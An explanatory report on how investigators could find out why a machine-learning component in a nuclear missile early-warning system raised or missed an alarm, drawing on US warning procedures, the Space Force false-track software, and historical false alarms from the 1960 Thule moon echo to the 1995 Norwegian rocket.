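# Finding out why an AI component in a nuclear early-warning system did or did not react

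## How missile early warning works and where machine learning enters it

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, software and crews that detect missile launches and tell a government whether it is under attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. Most of what the sensors pick up is harmless, such as sunlight, fires, aircraft and passing satellites. Hand-written software and trained crews have long separated these signals from signs of a missile launch, and armed forces now want machine learning to do part of this work. Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to past data.

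When an AI component in an early-warning system raises an alarm over something harmless, or ignores a real missile, someone has to find out why. In older software an engineer can look up the rule that produced the result, but a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, has no such rule, so the engineer has to infer the cause from recordings and experiments. No accident caused by a deep-learning early-warning component is publicly known, so the evidence on how to investigate one comes from older false warnings, accidents with other automated systems, laboratory studies, and what governments and contractors have published about new warning software.

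### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lays out the American sequence for an incoming Russian missile, timed in minutes from the missile's launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and sends the data to several warning centres |
| 4 | Warning crews must report their initial confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
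| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the Pentagon war room an order |
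| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The software that recognises a launch does its most consequential work between minutes one and four of this sequence. According to Buckley Space Force Base, the Colorado home of US missile-warning squadrons, the satellites carry infrared sensors that detect rocket plumes against the Earth's background. Software on the ground picks candidate detections out of that background and joins successive ones into a track, a series treated as one moving object. It then classifies the track by whether the object brightens, climbs and accelerates as a missile would. The crew examines what reaches the screen and states its confidence.

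There is little raw evidence to examine, because a missile's plume lasts only as long as its motor burns. Blair allowed four to seven minutes for the burn, but *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk in the American Physical Society's meetings archive, gives about 170 seconds for a solid-propellant intercontinental missile. If the shorter figure is right, the motor has already burned out when the crew reports, and the infrared recording an investigator would later have to work from lasts less than three minutes.

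*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction that US Strategic Command released, with redactions, under the US Freedom of Information Act. The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means identifying a missile launch or nuclear explosion against background noise. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, makes the final assessment. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of the instruction, as Hayes acknowledges, but the division of labour probably survives.

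The division between detection and discrimination matters for an investigation because a correct detection can still lead to a wrong warning. If the software flags a test missile fired out to sea, the detection is correct because the missile is real. An attack warning based on that detection would be a failure of discrimination, and the trained component might not be at fault.

### Dual phenomenology

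The main safeguard against a mistaken alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. In the American system these are infrared satellites and radar. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US military requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming missile before launching a retaliatory strike. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed lists warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland, California and England, along with an older radar that characterises attacks.

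Suppose that in some period the infrared sensors produce a convincing false sign of an attack with probability *p*, and the radars do so with probability *q*. If the causes are independent, the probability that both do so in that period is *p* × *q*. If *p* and *q* are each one in a thousand, that probability is one in a million. For example, sunlight on a cloud can resemble a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar echo of an object on a ballistic path.

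Stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same spot from different angles, helps locate a plume in three dimensions. It does not amount to dual phenomenology, because a stimulus that misleads one satellite may well mislead the other. Two sensors of different kinds also fall short if their data pass through the same software before a human compares them, because an error in that software could affect both.

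Timing also limits the safeguard. In Blair's sequence, the radars report ten to fifteen minutes after launch, but the president may hear of the threat as early as minute four. The first call can therefore rest on infrared evidence alone, sorted by software. Radar confirmation comes in time for the decision, but by then the most senior people in the government are already on a conference call because of the software's first classification. Coverage is also incomplete. According to Hayes, Strategic Command rates its infrared or radar coverage "green", the best grade, once it covers 75 per cent of a threat area.

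### Written rules and trained networks

Early-warning systems have long used automation. Vladislav Chernavskikh, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024), notes that they already rely on rule-based artificial intelligence to identify a launch and its trajectory, and pass the result to human operators for validation. To take an invented example, a rule might require the system to report a track if it stays brighter than a set level for six scans in a row and its speed rises throughout. After a false alarm, an engineer can check the recorded values, see that the object met both conditions, and consider whether the threshold should be eight scans instead of six. The drawback is that programmers must keep extending the rules as new situations turn up.

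A trained network instead computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*; *θ*) from an input *x*, which may be raw pixels or a list of measurements such as speed and altitude. Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, often millions of numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by some of those numbers, adds others, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Engineers supply many examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts *θ* little by little until the scores match those answers well, so nobody chooses the numbers by hand. In use, the system raises an alarm when *s* reaches a threshold *τ*.

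After a false alarm, the investigator can print out every number in *θ*, but no single number will stand for "bright cloud". This is why Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, calls deep learning a black box and doubts that anyone can reliably discern how it arrived at a given output. The term can mislead, because the arithmetic is entirely open to inspection. The investigator lacks a translation of that arithmetic into reasons, but can still run experiments on the model if they have the input and the exact version.

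Machine learning includes more than deep learning. A small decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to a track, is learned from data, as a neural network is, but a person can read it in full. An investigator needs to know which kind of model the system uses before choosing a method. That information is not public for the one American case with published figures.

### The four outcomes

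Whatever the software, each event it examines ends in one of four ways.

| | A missile is there | No missile is there |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Correct alarm: the software flags a test launch | False alarm: the software takes sunlight on high cloud for a plume, as Soviet software did in 1983 |
| **No alarm** | Missed detection: the software discards the track of a new missile type as noise | Correct silence: the software passes over an aurora or a jet's afterburner |

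The harmless entries are physical things that a sensor detects, unlike a broken circuit or a test tape left running. The 2011 instruction lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as the background against which crews must find a launch, and Hayes adds afterburners and other strong heat sources. An investigation depends from the start on whether the stimulus was real. If it was, the sensor did its job and the question is why the software classified the event as it did. If nothing was there, the fault lies earlier in the processing chain.

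A missed detection is a classifier's error only if the sensor data contained a signal of the missile. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast to escape detection for their whole flight, and a classifier that received no signal from them would not be at fault.

Lowering the threshold *τ* catches fainter or more unusual missiles but also lets more glare through, and raising it does the reverse. Strategic Command acknowledged this in 2011, before the present wave of machine learning. In a passage quoted by Hayes, it said that the relation is adjustable but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". The command also made the trade-off differently for different users. For troops within range of short-range missiles, it accepts more false reports so that warnings arrive faster. Strategic warning, on which a nuclear decision might rest, is supposed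 to be unambiguous. The same satellites feed both, so a setting that suits one user can look like a malfunction to the other.

### False Track Reduction

The best documented American attempt to use machine learning in missile early warning is a Space Force project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) is the official account from Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment. Anita McCorvey, who directed the command's support for space sensors, and her team entered the idea in an internal competition in 2022 and won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million.

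Personnel were then tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The new software uses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false while it is still developing. The team built it using logs of past operations. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding a real one. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real, and the fewer there were, the weaker the evidence that the software would not miss a missile.

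Removing 80 per cent of the 1,200 false tracks for each real one leaves 240, so well over 99 per cent of the remaining tracks would still be false. The reduction would be a great relief for a crew, but the base rate, the share of real missiles among all the events examined, would still be very low.

These figures are hard to reconcile with others. 6,500 events and a ratio of 1,200 to one imply five or six real launches a month. But in July 2025, according to Buckley Space Force Base, a Space Force general spoke of thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events over two years, a ratio nearer ten to one. Hayes mentions six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East account for some of the gap, but a likelier explanation is that the two ratios count different things, perhaps raw software tracks in one case and events that crews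 had already screened in the other. An investigator who wanted to know how often the component errs would first have to establish what each ratio counts, because the error rate depends on which events are included.

No public document states that the software is a deep network. A list of dozens of measured features would suit a decision tree, or a large collection of them, at least as well. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported that Northrop Grumman was developing the software. It quoted John Stengel, a director at the company, on the software's "profiles", which are proven characteristics of missiles such as speed, shape and altitude. That sounds more like sorting by features than a network processing raw images, but the evidence is weak either way. Stengel also said that whenever a foreign military modifies or introduces a weapon, the developers must add it to the training scenarios.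 Until they do, the software could plausibly miss the new missile.

The two accounts differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders wrote that the aim was to reduce the false events "presented to operators", and quoted McCorvey on minimising what an operator has to read and evaluate. That suggests the software removes these tracks from the screen. Stengel, however, told C4ISRNET that the system marks a track as doubtful and still shows it to the operator, who decides.

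Software that hides tracks it classifies as noise would fail differently from software that only labels them. If it hid the track of a real missile, the crew would have nothing to question, and only a stored copy of the rejected data, a radar or the impact would expose the mistake. If it mislabelled the track but still showed it, the crew could overrule the label. The risk would then be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which a label that is right hundreds of times in a row would encourage. The inquiry afterwards would also differ. Strategic Command's 2011 rules for theatre warning crews, reproduced by Hayes, defined a "mission failure" as a qualifying missile event "not released by an operator", but an operator cannot release a track that the software has withheld.

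Both accounts may be accurate. They might describe different versions of the software, or a single version might use different thresholds to drop hopeless tracks and label doubtful ones. There is not enough published material to tell.

It also does not show whether the software ever went into use. The official plan called for operational acceptance by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that Northrop's algorithms would enter operational use in 2025 at the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US constellation of warning satellites. No public announcement confirms that this happened. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still described the software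 only as something Northrop was developing in 2024.

On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the second delivery of a different upgrade, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). FORGE is the new ground system for SBIRS and the satellites that will follow it. Space Operations Command said the delivery brought mission data processing into the squadron's operations. Space Systems Command listed FORGE's four parts as a software framework, processing applications written by SciTec, command and control, and relay ground stations. It said the system improves sensor processing, extends tracking and detects threats faster. Neither announcement mentions machine learning or False Track Reduction. The false-track software may be running inside SBIRS, may have moved into FORGE, or may have stalled.

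### A request for threat fusion

False Track Reduction uses one kind of sensor data for a narrow task. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, has since asked for a much broader system in its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due by 24 September 2026. The system would combine satellite imagery, live video, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It would have to handle bursts of up to about five gigabytes a minute and display data within five seconds of arrival, with an objective of two seconds.

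The output would include alerts with a confidence score, for use with an analyst in the loop, under human supervision, or in automated workflows. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discussed the request in the context of missile defence, where operators must decide in moments how to use scarce interceptors. DIU does not single out nuclear warning, but nuclear warning relies on radar and infrared data on missiles, and a tool that proved itself in missile defence would be an obvious candidate for it.

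In its request, DIU wants the system to find patterns and predict threat behaviour "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". It also wants transparent reasoning, a record of where each piece of data came from, documentation of models and training data, and several years of stored data for analysis after an event. The record-keeping demands are sensible and achievable. Transparent reasoning is harder to reconcile with the demand for patterns beyond human analysis, because analysts may be unable to check even a readable explanation of a pattern they could not find themselves, especially in five seconds.

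Fusion also works against dual phenomenology. The product *p* × *q* holds only while the infrared and radar judgments stay independent. Once a single model weighs both feeds, together with intelligence reports that may already have made everyone tense, one flaw in the model can bias the whole assessment. The crew also can no longer tell from a score of 0.97 whether both sensors agreed or one strong signal produced it. A separate display for each sensor would preserve the cross-check, but DIU's list of required attributes does not include separate displays.

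Other projects use machine learning closer to the sensor. SpaceNews reported that the Space Development Agency, which is building a network of missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, chose the California company EpiSci to write software that detects hypersonic missiles (those flying at least five times the speed of sound) in satellite data. A detection error would occur before any track exists, so an investigator would have to examine the sensor data itself.

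### Other nuclear-armed states

There is little public evidence from outside the United States. SIPRI found that all nine nuclear-armed states had shown interest in advanced artificial intelligence for their armed forces, but that secrecy severely limits what anyone can learn about its nuclear uses. India was planning 50 surveillance satellites with some form of AI and was looking into deep learning for radar. For Russia, Chernavskikh cited a reported AI control function for the S-500 air-defence system and studies that suggest an interest in machine learning for air and missile defence. This evidence does not establish that either country uses a trained network to sort warnings of nuclear attack.

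China's warning system is worth watching because it is still developing. The Jamestown Foundation, citing the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power, describes large phased-array radars and infrared satellites meant to let China launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike lands. Under this posture, China would have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch and would be exposed to false signals, as the Cold War powers were. It is not publicly known whether the system uses machine learning.

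Saltini, who convened experts from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, reported that all five states see value in AI for early threat detection and insist on human oversight of nuclear decisions. It was unclear how far they agreed on what human oversight means.

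## What was found out about earlier false warnings

Investigators found some kind of cause for each of five false warnings between 1960 and 1995, all of which involved warning systems that contained no machine learning. Several of the findings are less complete than popular accounts suggest.

| Case | What lay behind the warning | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, Thule radar, Greenland | Echoes from the rising moon | Real stimulus, wrongly classified |
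| 1979, NORAD | Simulated attack data on the live display | False data inside the system |
| 1980, NORAD | A failing chip in a communications device | False data inside the system |
| 1983, Soviet satellites | Sunlight on high cloud | Real stimulus, wrongly classified |
| 1995, Russian radar | A Norwegian research rocket | Correct detection, unclear meaning |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), separated warnings that began with something a sensor picked up from those that began with a fault in a computer or a communications link. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US warning staff held 3,703 routine conferences, all of them over a physical phenomenon or a change in the sensors' set-up, and another 147 over detections of possible threats to North America. Equipment faults were far rarer, at perhaps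 two or three a year according to NORAD spokesmen, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a launch. In November, simulated data produced a warning of a mass attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. In June a chip failed and produced false data. False data inside the system therefore accounted for two of the four serious alarms, though such faults were only a handful among thousands of events. This is probably because software and crews screen what the sensors report, but data that goes wrong further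 along has already passed that screening.

### The moon over Thule

The radar station at Thule first became operational on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the moon rose in front of it, and the display at NORAD in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official account of the radar network, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where missiles would land followed.

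The radar swept two thin, fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees, and a computer estimated an object's path from the readings. A radar calculates distance as *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the echo's delay. At the edge of Thule's range, about 4,600 kilometres, the delay is roughly 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, and by then the radar had sent out more pulses. The equipment matched the moon's echo to a recent pulse, so the moon appeared to be as close as a missile.

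The timing also showed that the object was the moon and not a missile. Ray recorded that it crossed the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one. At a range of 4,000 kilometres, the fans are about 240 kilometres apart, and a missile climbing at several kilometres a second would cross that gap in about a minute.

If Time is right, Brainerd Holmes, who ran the project at the contractor RCA, worked out the cause that same night after hearing the signals described over the telephone at home. In a technician's memoir, *BMEWS*, McManus (1996) wrote that analysts puzzled over the signals for several hours inside Cheyenne Mountain, but NORAD didn't move into that complex until 1966. McManus is probably more reliable on the equipment at Thule, where he worked. He described the remedy as a "Moon Gater", which shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so that the receiver was on a different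 frequency when an echo returned from the moon. Operators switched it on when they expected a moonrise.

It is still uncertain how serious the alarm was. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, wrote that the system had reported a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent, and Wright (2015) repeated the figure in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. Ray gave only the alarm level, and the percentage may be a later interpretation of level five. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reported dozens of missiles, while McManus's memoir described thousands of warnings. Time reported that bombers were waiting on the runways, while Ray described the staff as calm. These differences do not affect the technical finding, which is secure because the delay, the timing and the remedy all fit it.

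The finding was also narrow, because each cause of false alarms needed its own diagnosis and remedy. In Ray's summary, the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Borning observed that nobody had thought of the moon. After engineers had dealt with the moon, signal generators used in maintenance and vehicles driving near the antennas set off further alarms. Satellites and their fragments then caused more, until a modification in July 1961 kept them out as well.

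### Sunlight on cloud, 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm had a similar cause, but its diagnosis is much less well documented. Public knowledge of it comes largely from interviews with the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, from the recollections of General Yuri Votintsev, and from the work of the journalist David Hoffman, who published the history *The Dead Hand* in 2009.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow, reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. They rated the reliability of the information as high. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

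Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew that the satellite system, which had entered service the year before, still had faults. Staff who watched the satellite's picture directly could see no plume. Later, when real missiles would have come over the horizon, the ground radars showed nothing. Petrov also admitted that he had been far from certain.

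Petrov's argument about the five missiles concerned American strategy and required no knowledge of sensors. A report of five missiles was much more likely to come from a fault than from an attack, because an attacker would expect devastating retaliation from the forces that five missiles left intact. The reasoning was good, but it depended on the false report describing an implausible attack. If the sunlight had produced a report of several hundred launches, the same argument would have supported the conclusion that the attack was real, and Petrov's only remaining reasons for doubt would have been his distrust of the software and the picture, which showed no missiles.

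The official inquiry traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high cloud. The satellites followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising plume would stand out against dark space rather than the bright Earth. This angle was supposed to keep reflections out of view, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the cloud tops and the satellite happened to line up so that reflected sunlight reached the sensor. Programmers then rewrote the part of the software that filtered out such signals.

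The Soviet authorities never published which test in the software the reflections had passed, or how the computers produced a high reliability rating. Without an official report, even the length of the inquiry is known only from recollections. How dangerous the false alarm was is also disputed. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no single officer could have started or prevented a war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems. Investigators reprimanded Petrov for failing to keep the log during the alarm, and he replied that he had held a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

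### Exercise data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the event to President Carter in a secret report, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. A test scenario had appeared on the live warning display, and NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that it was false. But within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon had noticed contradictions, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected none. The infrared satellites detected no launches either. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

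By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but his version deserves more weight because it was secret and written within two weeks of the event.

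The most famous detail, the 3 a.m. phone call, is also doubtful. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes Robert Gates's memoir, in which an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and eventually reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Three calls, with time between them for checking, are hard to fit into Brown's six minutes. The alarm of June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, which fits the story better, so Gates may have merged the two events.

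The false alarm happened while NORAD was using attack-simulation software to test its new computer system, known as 427M. The simulated data passed into the live display, and nobody could establish why. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* gives the usual explanation, that somebody inserted a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Borning blamed a human error that connected a test computer to the live system.

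The official investigation supports this more cautious version. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force chief of staff on a review board modelled on those that investigate aircraft accidents. The board spent four months on tests and analysis, ending with a test on 14 February 1980, but could not reproduce the exact failure of the device involved, a message generator and recorder. Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

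NORAD nevertheless found a convincing remedy. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, says that NORAD installed a separate $16 million test site with computers that could do the same work as the live ones. NORAD had asked for a separate test system before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of money. Whichever explanation of the 1979 leak is correct, simulated data can't leak from the live machines onto the live display if nobody runs simulated attacks on them.

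### The chip at NORAD, 1980

The following year's alarms began with a glitch on 28 May, which Brown described to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while 9,000 appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command centre. Nobody acted on the displays, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show missiles and soon listed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

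The officers had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater recorded three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. According to Brown, SAC still took 33 minutes to end its alert. Borning gave a time of three minutes and 12 seconds, which may refer only to the discussion among the senior duty officers.

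The pattern of false displays also helped the engineers locate the fault. NORAD's own screen had stayed clear because its data came by another route. The error must therefore have arisen after the main computers had analysed the sensor data and before the results reached the other command posts. A multiplexer, a small computer that put the results into messages for transmission, sat between those points. To test the lines, it constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. One of its circuits was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

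NORAD kept the system in the same configuration, hoping the fault would return, and on 6 June it did. SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. A software change made after 3 June should have caught a repeat of the error but didn't. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. By 7 June, ten days after the first glitch, Brown could tell Carter which device was responsible. By the middle of the month, a task force suspected one chip, a type 74175 that cost 46 cents.

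This is the clearest diagnosis of the five. The engineers had several chances to observe the fault because it recurred with the same symptoms. They could isolate it by comparing what different screens showed, and take the suspect part out of service and replace it. Anyone who knew the message format could see why a single wrong digit would look like an attack.

The diagnosis did not fully explain the failure. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts*, dated 2 August 1980, Brown told Carter that the experts were almost certain the chip was at fault but still didn't know what had physically gone wrong inside it. Four separate analyses of the tarnish on its pins, listed by Hart and Goldwater, found that tarnish had played no part. In July, Brown had reported that tests could not make the circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive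 points out that Brown's report seems to conflict with the senators' statement that NORAD had reproduced the mistake on 6 June. Perhaps the fault recurred in the working system but never on the test bench.

Besides the chip, Brown blamed software that checked too little for errors and the crew's inability to see what NORAD was sending out. He thought that if NORAD had corrected any one of these three problems beforehand, the false alerts would have been prevented or resolved sooner. This mattered for the repair because the system contained 552 circuit boards of broadly similar design, and replacing them all would have taken too long.

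The engineers therefore replaced the messages' existing error checks with a cyclic redundancy code. Computers had removed the old checks and recalculated them as a message moved through the system, so a message corrupted between two stages could receive a valid check. With the new code, the sender treats the message as a string of binary digits, divides it by an agreed divisor and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and if the message has been corrupted, the remainder will almost always be different. NORAD also gave its crew a display of outgoing messages and changed the filler so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.

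Opinions still differed on how dangerous the episode had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In testimony to Congress about the false warnings, GAO (1985) said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora. A Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, detected a large multi-stage rocket climbing steeply from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. It resembled a missile fired from an American submarine, possibly one meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack.

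The detection was correct, and a better classifier might well have produced the same report, because a research rocket and a military missile can look alike on radar. Russia's satellites watched the American missile fields, so they could not confirm or rule out a launch at sea. The crews had to track the rocket until they could tell from its path that it would come down well away from Russia.

Finding the cause took little technical work. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The remedy for this administrative failure was a more reliable way of passing on such notices. How far the alarm went is disputed. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but no Russian log of the event is public, so outsiders cannot check when he opened it or what his advisers told him.

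### From faulty parts to learned weights

Much of this experience applies to a warning system that contains a neural network. Such a system would still have displays, communication links and test data, and somebody would still have to pass on notices of research launches. If a failing part corrupted the network's input, an investigator could find it as NORAD did, by comparing what different screens and sensors showed, without needing to understand the network.

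The harder comparison is with the 1960 false warning, in which the equipment misinterpreted a real signal. Holmes could state the fault in one sentence: the equipment accepted echoes that arrived far too late. From this, the engineers could predict that the next moonrise would cause another alarm. They could also specify which echoes their fix would exclude and check that the circuit excluded them.

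Suppose that a network trained on infrared images gives a high score to sunlit cloud. The engineers can add those images to the training data and retrain the network, but this may change millions of parameters. Nobody can confirm that the error is gone by reading the new parameters, so the engineers have to decide which clouds count as similar and test the new version on them.

The older warning systems were hard to understand even though they ran on written rules. GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in NORAD's system, far too many for any one person to understand. After a four-month inquiry, investigators could not explain how test data had reached the live display in 1979. The independent experts who examined the 1980 failure doubted that so large a system could ever be completely failure-proof. The public explanation of the 1983 false warning attributes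 it to sunlight but has never identified the software rule that let it through. Written rules could in principle be inspected, but investigators in these cases relied mostly on experiment and elimination, which also work on a neural network. A network is in one respect easier to study, because its parameters can be copied and run on the same input many times, whereas investigators could not make NORAD's chip fail on demand.

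The objection is persuasive about finding a cause but less so about confirming a repair. The engineers at Thule could promise that the moon would not set off the alarm again, although they could not rule out other triggers, and satellites soon set it off. With a retrained network, engineers could base even that narrow promise only on a sample of tests.

The Moon Gater, which stood between the radar and its computer, could reject echoes from the moon without rejecting missiles because no missile within the radar's range returns an echo after 2.6 seconds. Engineers could put a similar written rule around the network, but sunlight on cloud can appear in the same part of the picture as a real launch and at similar brightness. A rule that blocked every alarm from that area whenever the sun's position could cause a false one would also hide a missile fired at that moment.

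## Recording an event so that it can be replayed

An investigator can replay an event by running the neural network again on the input that misled it, if somebody kept that input, the exact version of the software and the network's original output. The recorders have to be running before anyone knows that an event will matter, and armed forces have sometimes decided not to use them.

During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used the Patriot system to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders did not use portable recorders because they believed these might shut the system down. As a result, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could know with any precision how often Patriot had hit its targets. About 9 per cent of launches left strong evidence of a destroyed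 Scud, such as wreckage with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16 per cent left weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close.

Israeli commanders did use recorders. Two weeks before a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, the US Army received Israeli recordings that pointed to a loss of accuracy. GAO later found that this fault caused the battery at Dhahran to look for the Scud in the wrong place.

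### What to store

| Item to store | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor frames | Was anything physically there, and did it resemble a missile? |
| Calibration files | Was the object really that bright, or had the sensor drifted? |
| Preprocessing steps and settings | Did the software create or remove the misleading feature before the network received the image? |
| Exact model version | Would the component that was running make the same error again? |
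| Thresholds | Was the score unusually high, or was the alarm setting low? |
| Scores over time | Did the score climb steadily or jump on a single frame? |
| Each operator's screen | Did the crew have the information to catch the error? |
| Operator actions | Which track did the crew examine, and did they accept or overrule the label? |
| Synchronised clocks | Did the crew act before or after the warning appeared? |

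The list is long because a warning passes through several stages, and a record of one stage may not show what happened at another. Suppose the software subtracts an estimate of the normal background from each infrared frame. An investigator can't tell from the subtracted images alone whether a bright spot was in the scene or came from a poor estimate, and needs the exact settings as well as the raw frames to work out what the network received if the system didn't keep the subtracted images. A checksum of the network's input, a short number computed from the data, would let engineers confirm that they had reconstructed that input correctly.

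Investigators of a missed missile would also need a recording of the screen to establish what the crew had seen, because it is unclear whether the Space Force's false-track software hides doubtful tracks or only labels them.

### The Vincennes tapes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically, but people had to identify them.

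Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, that it was between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and that it was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found all three claims wrong. Investigators could correct them because a courier had taken the ship's magnetic tapes to a naval laboratory, which sent its first results five days after the shootdown.

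According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. Several of the ship's crew remembered it descending, and some gave its altitude as 7,800 feet. The tapes also showed that the wreck fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, which could explain the number.

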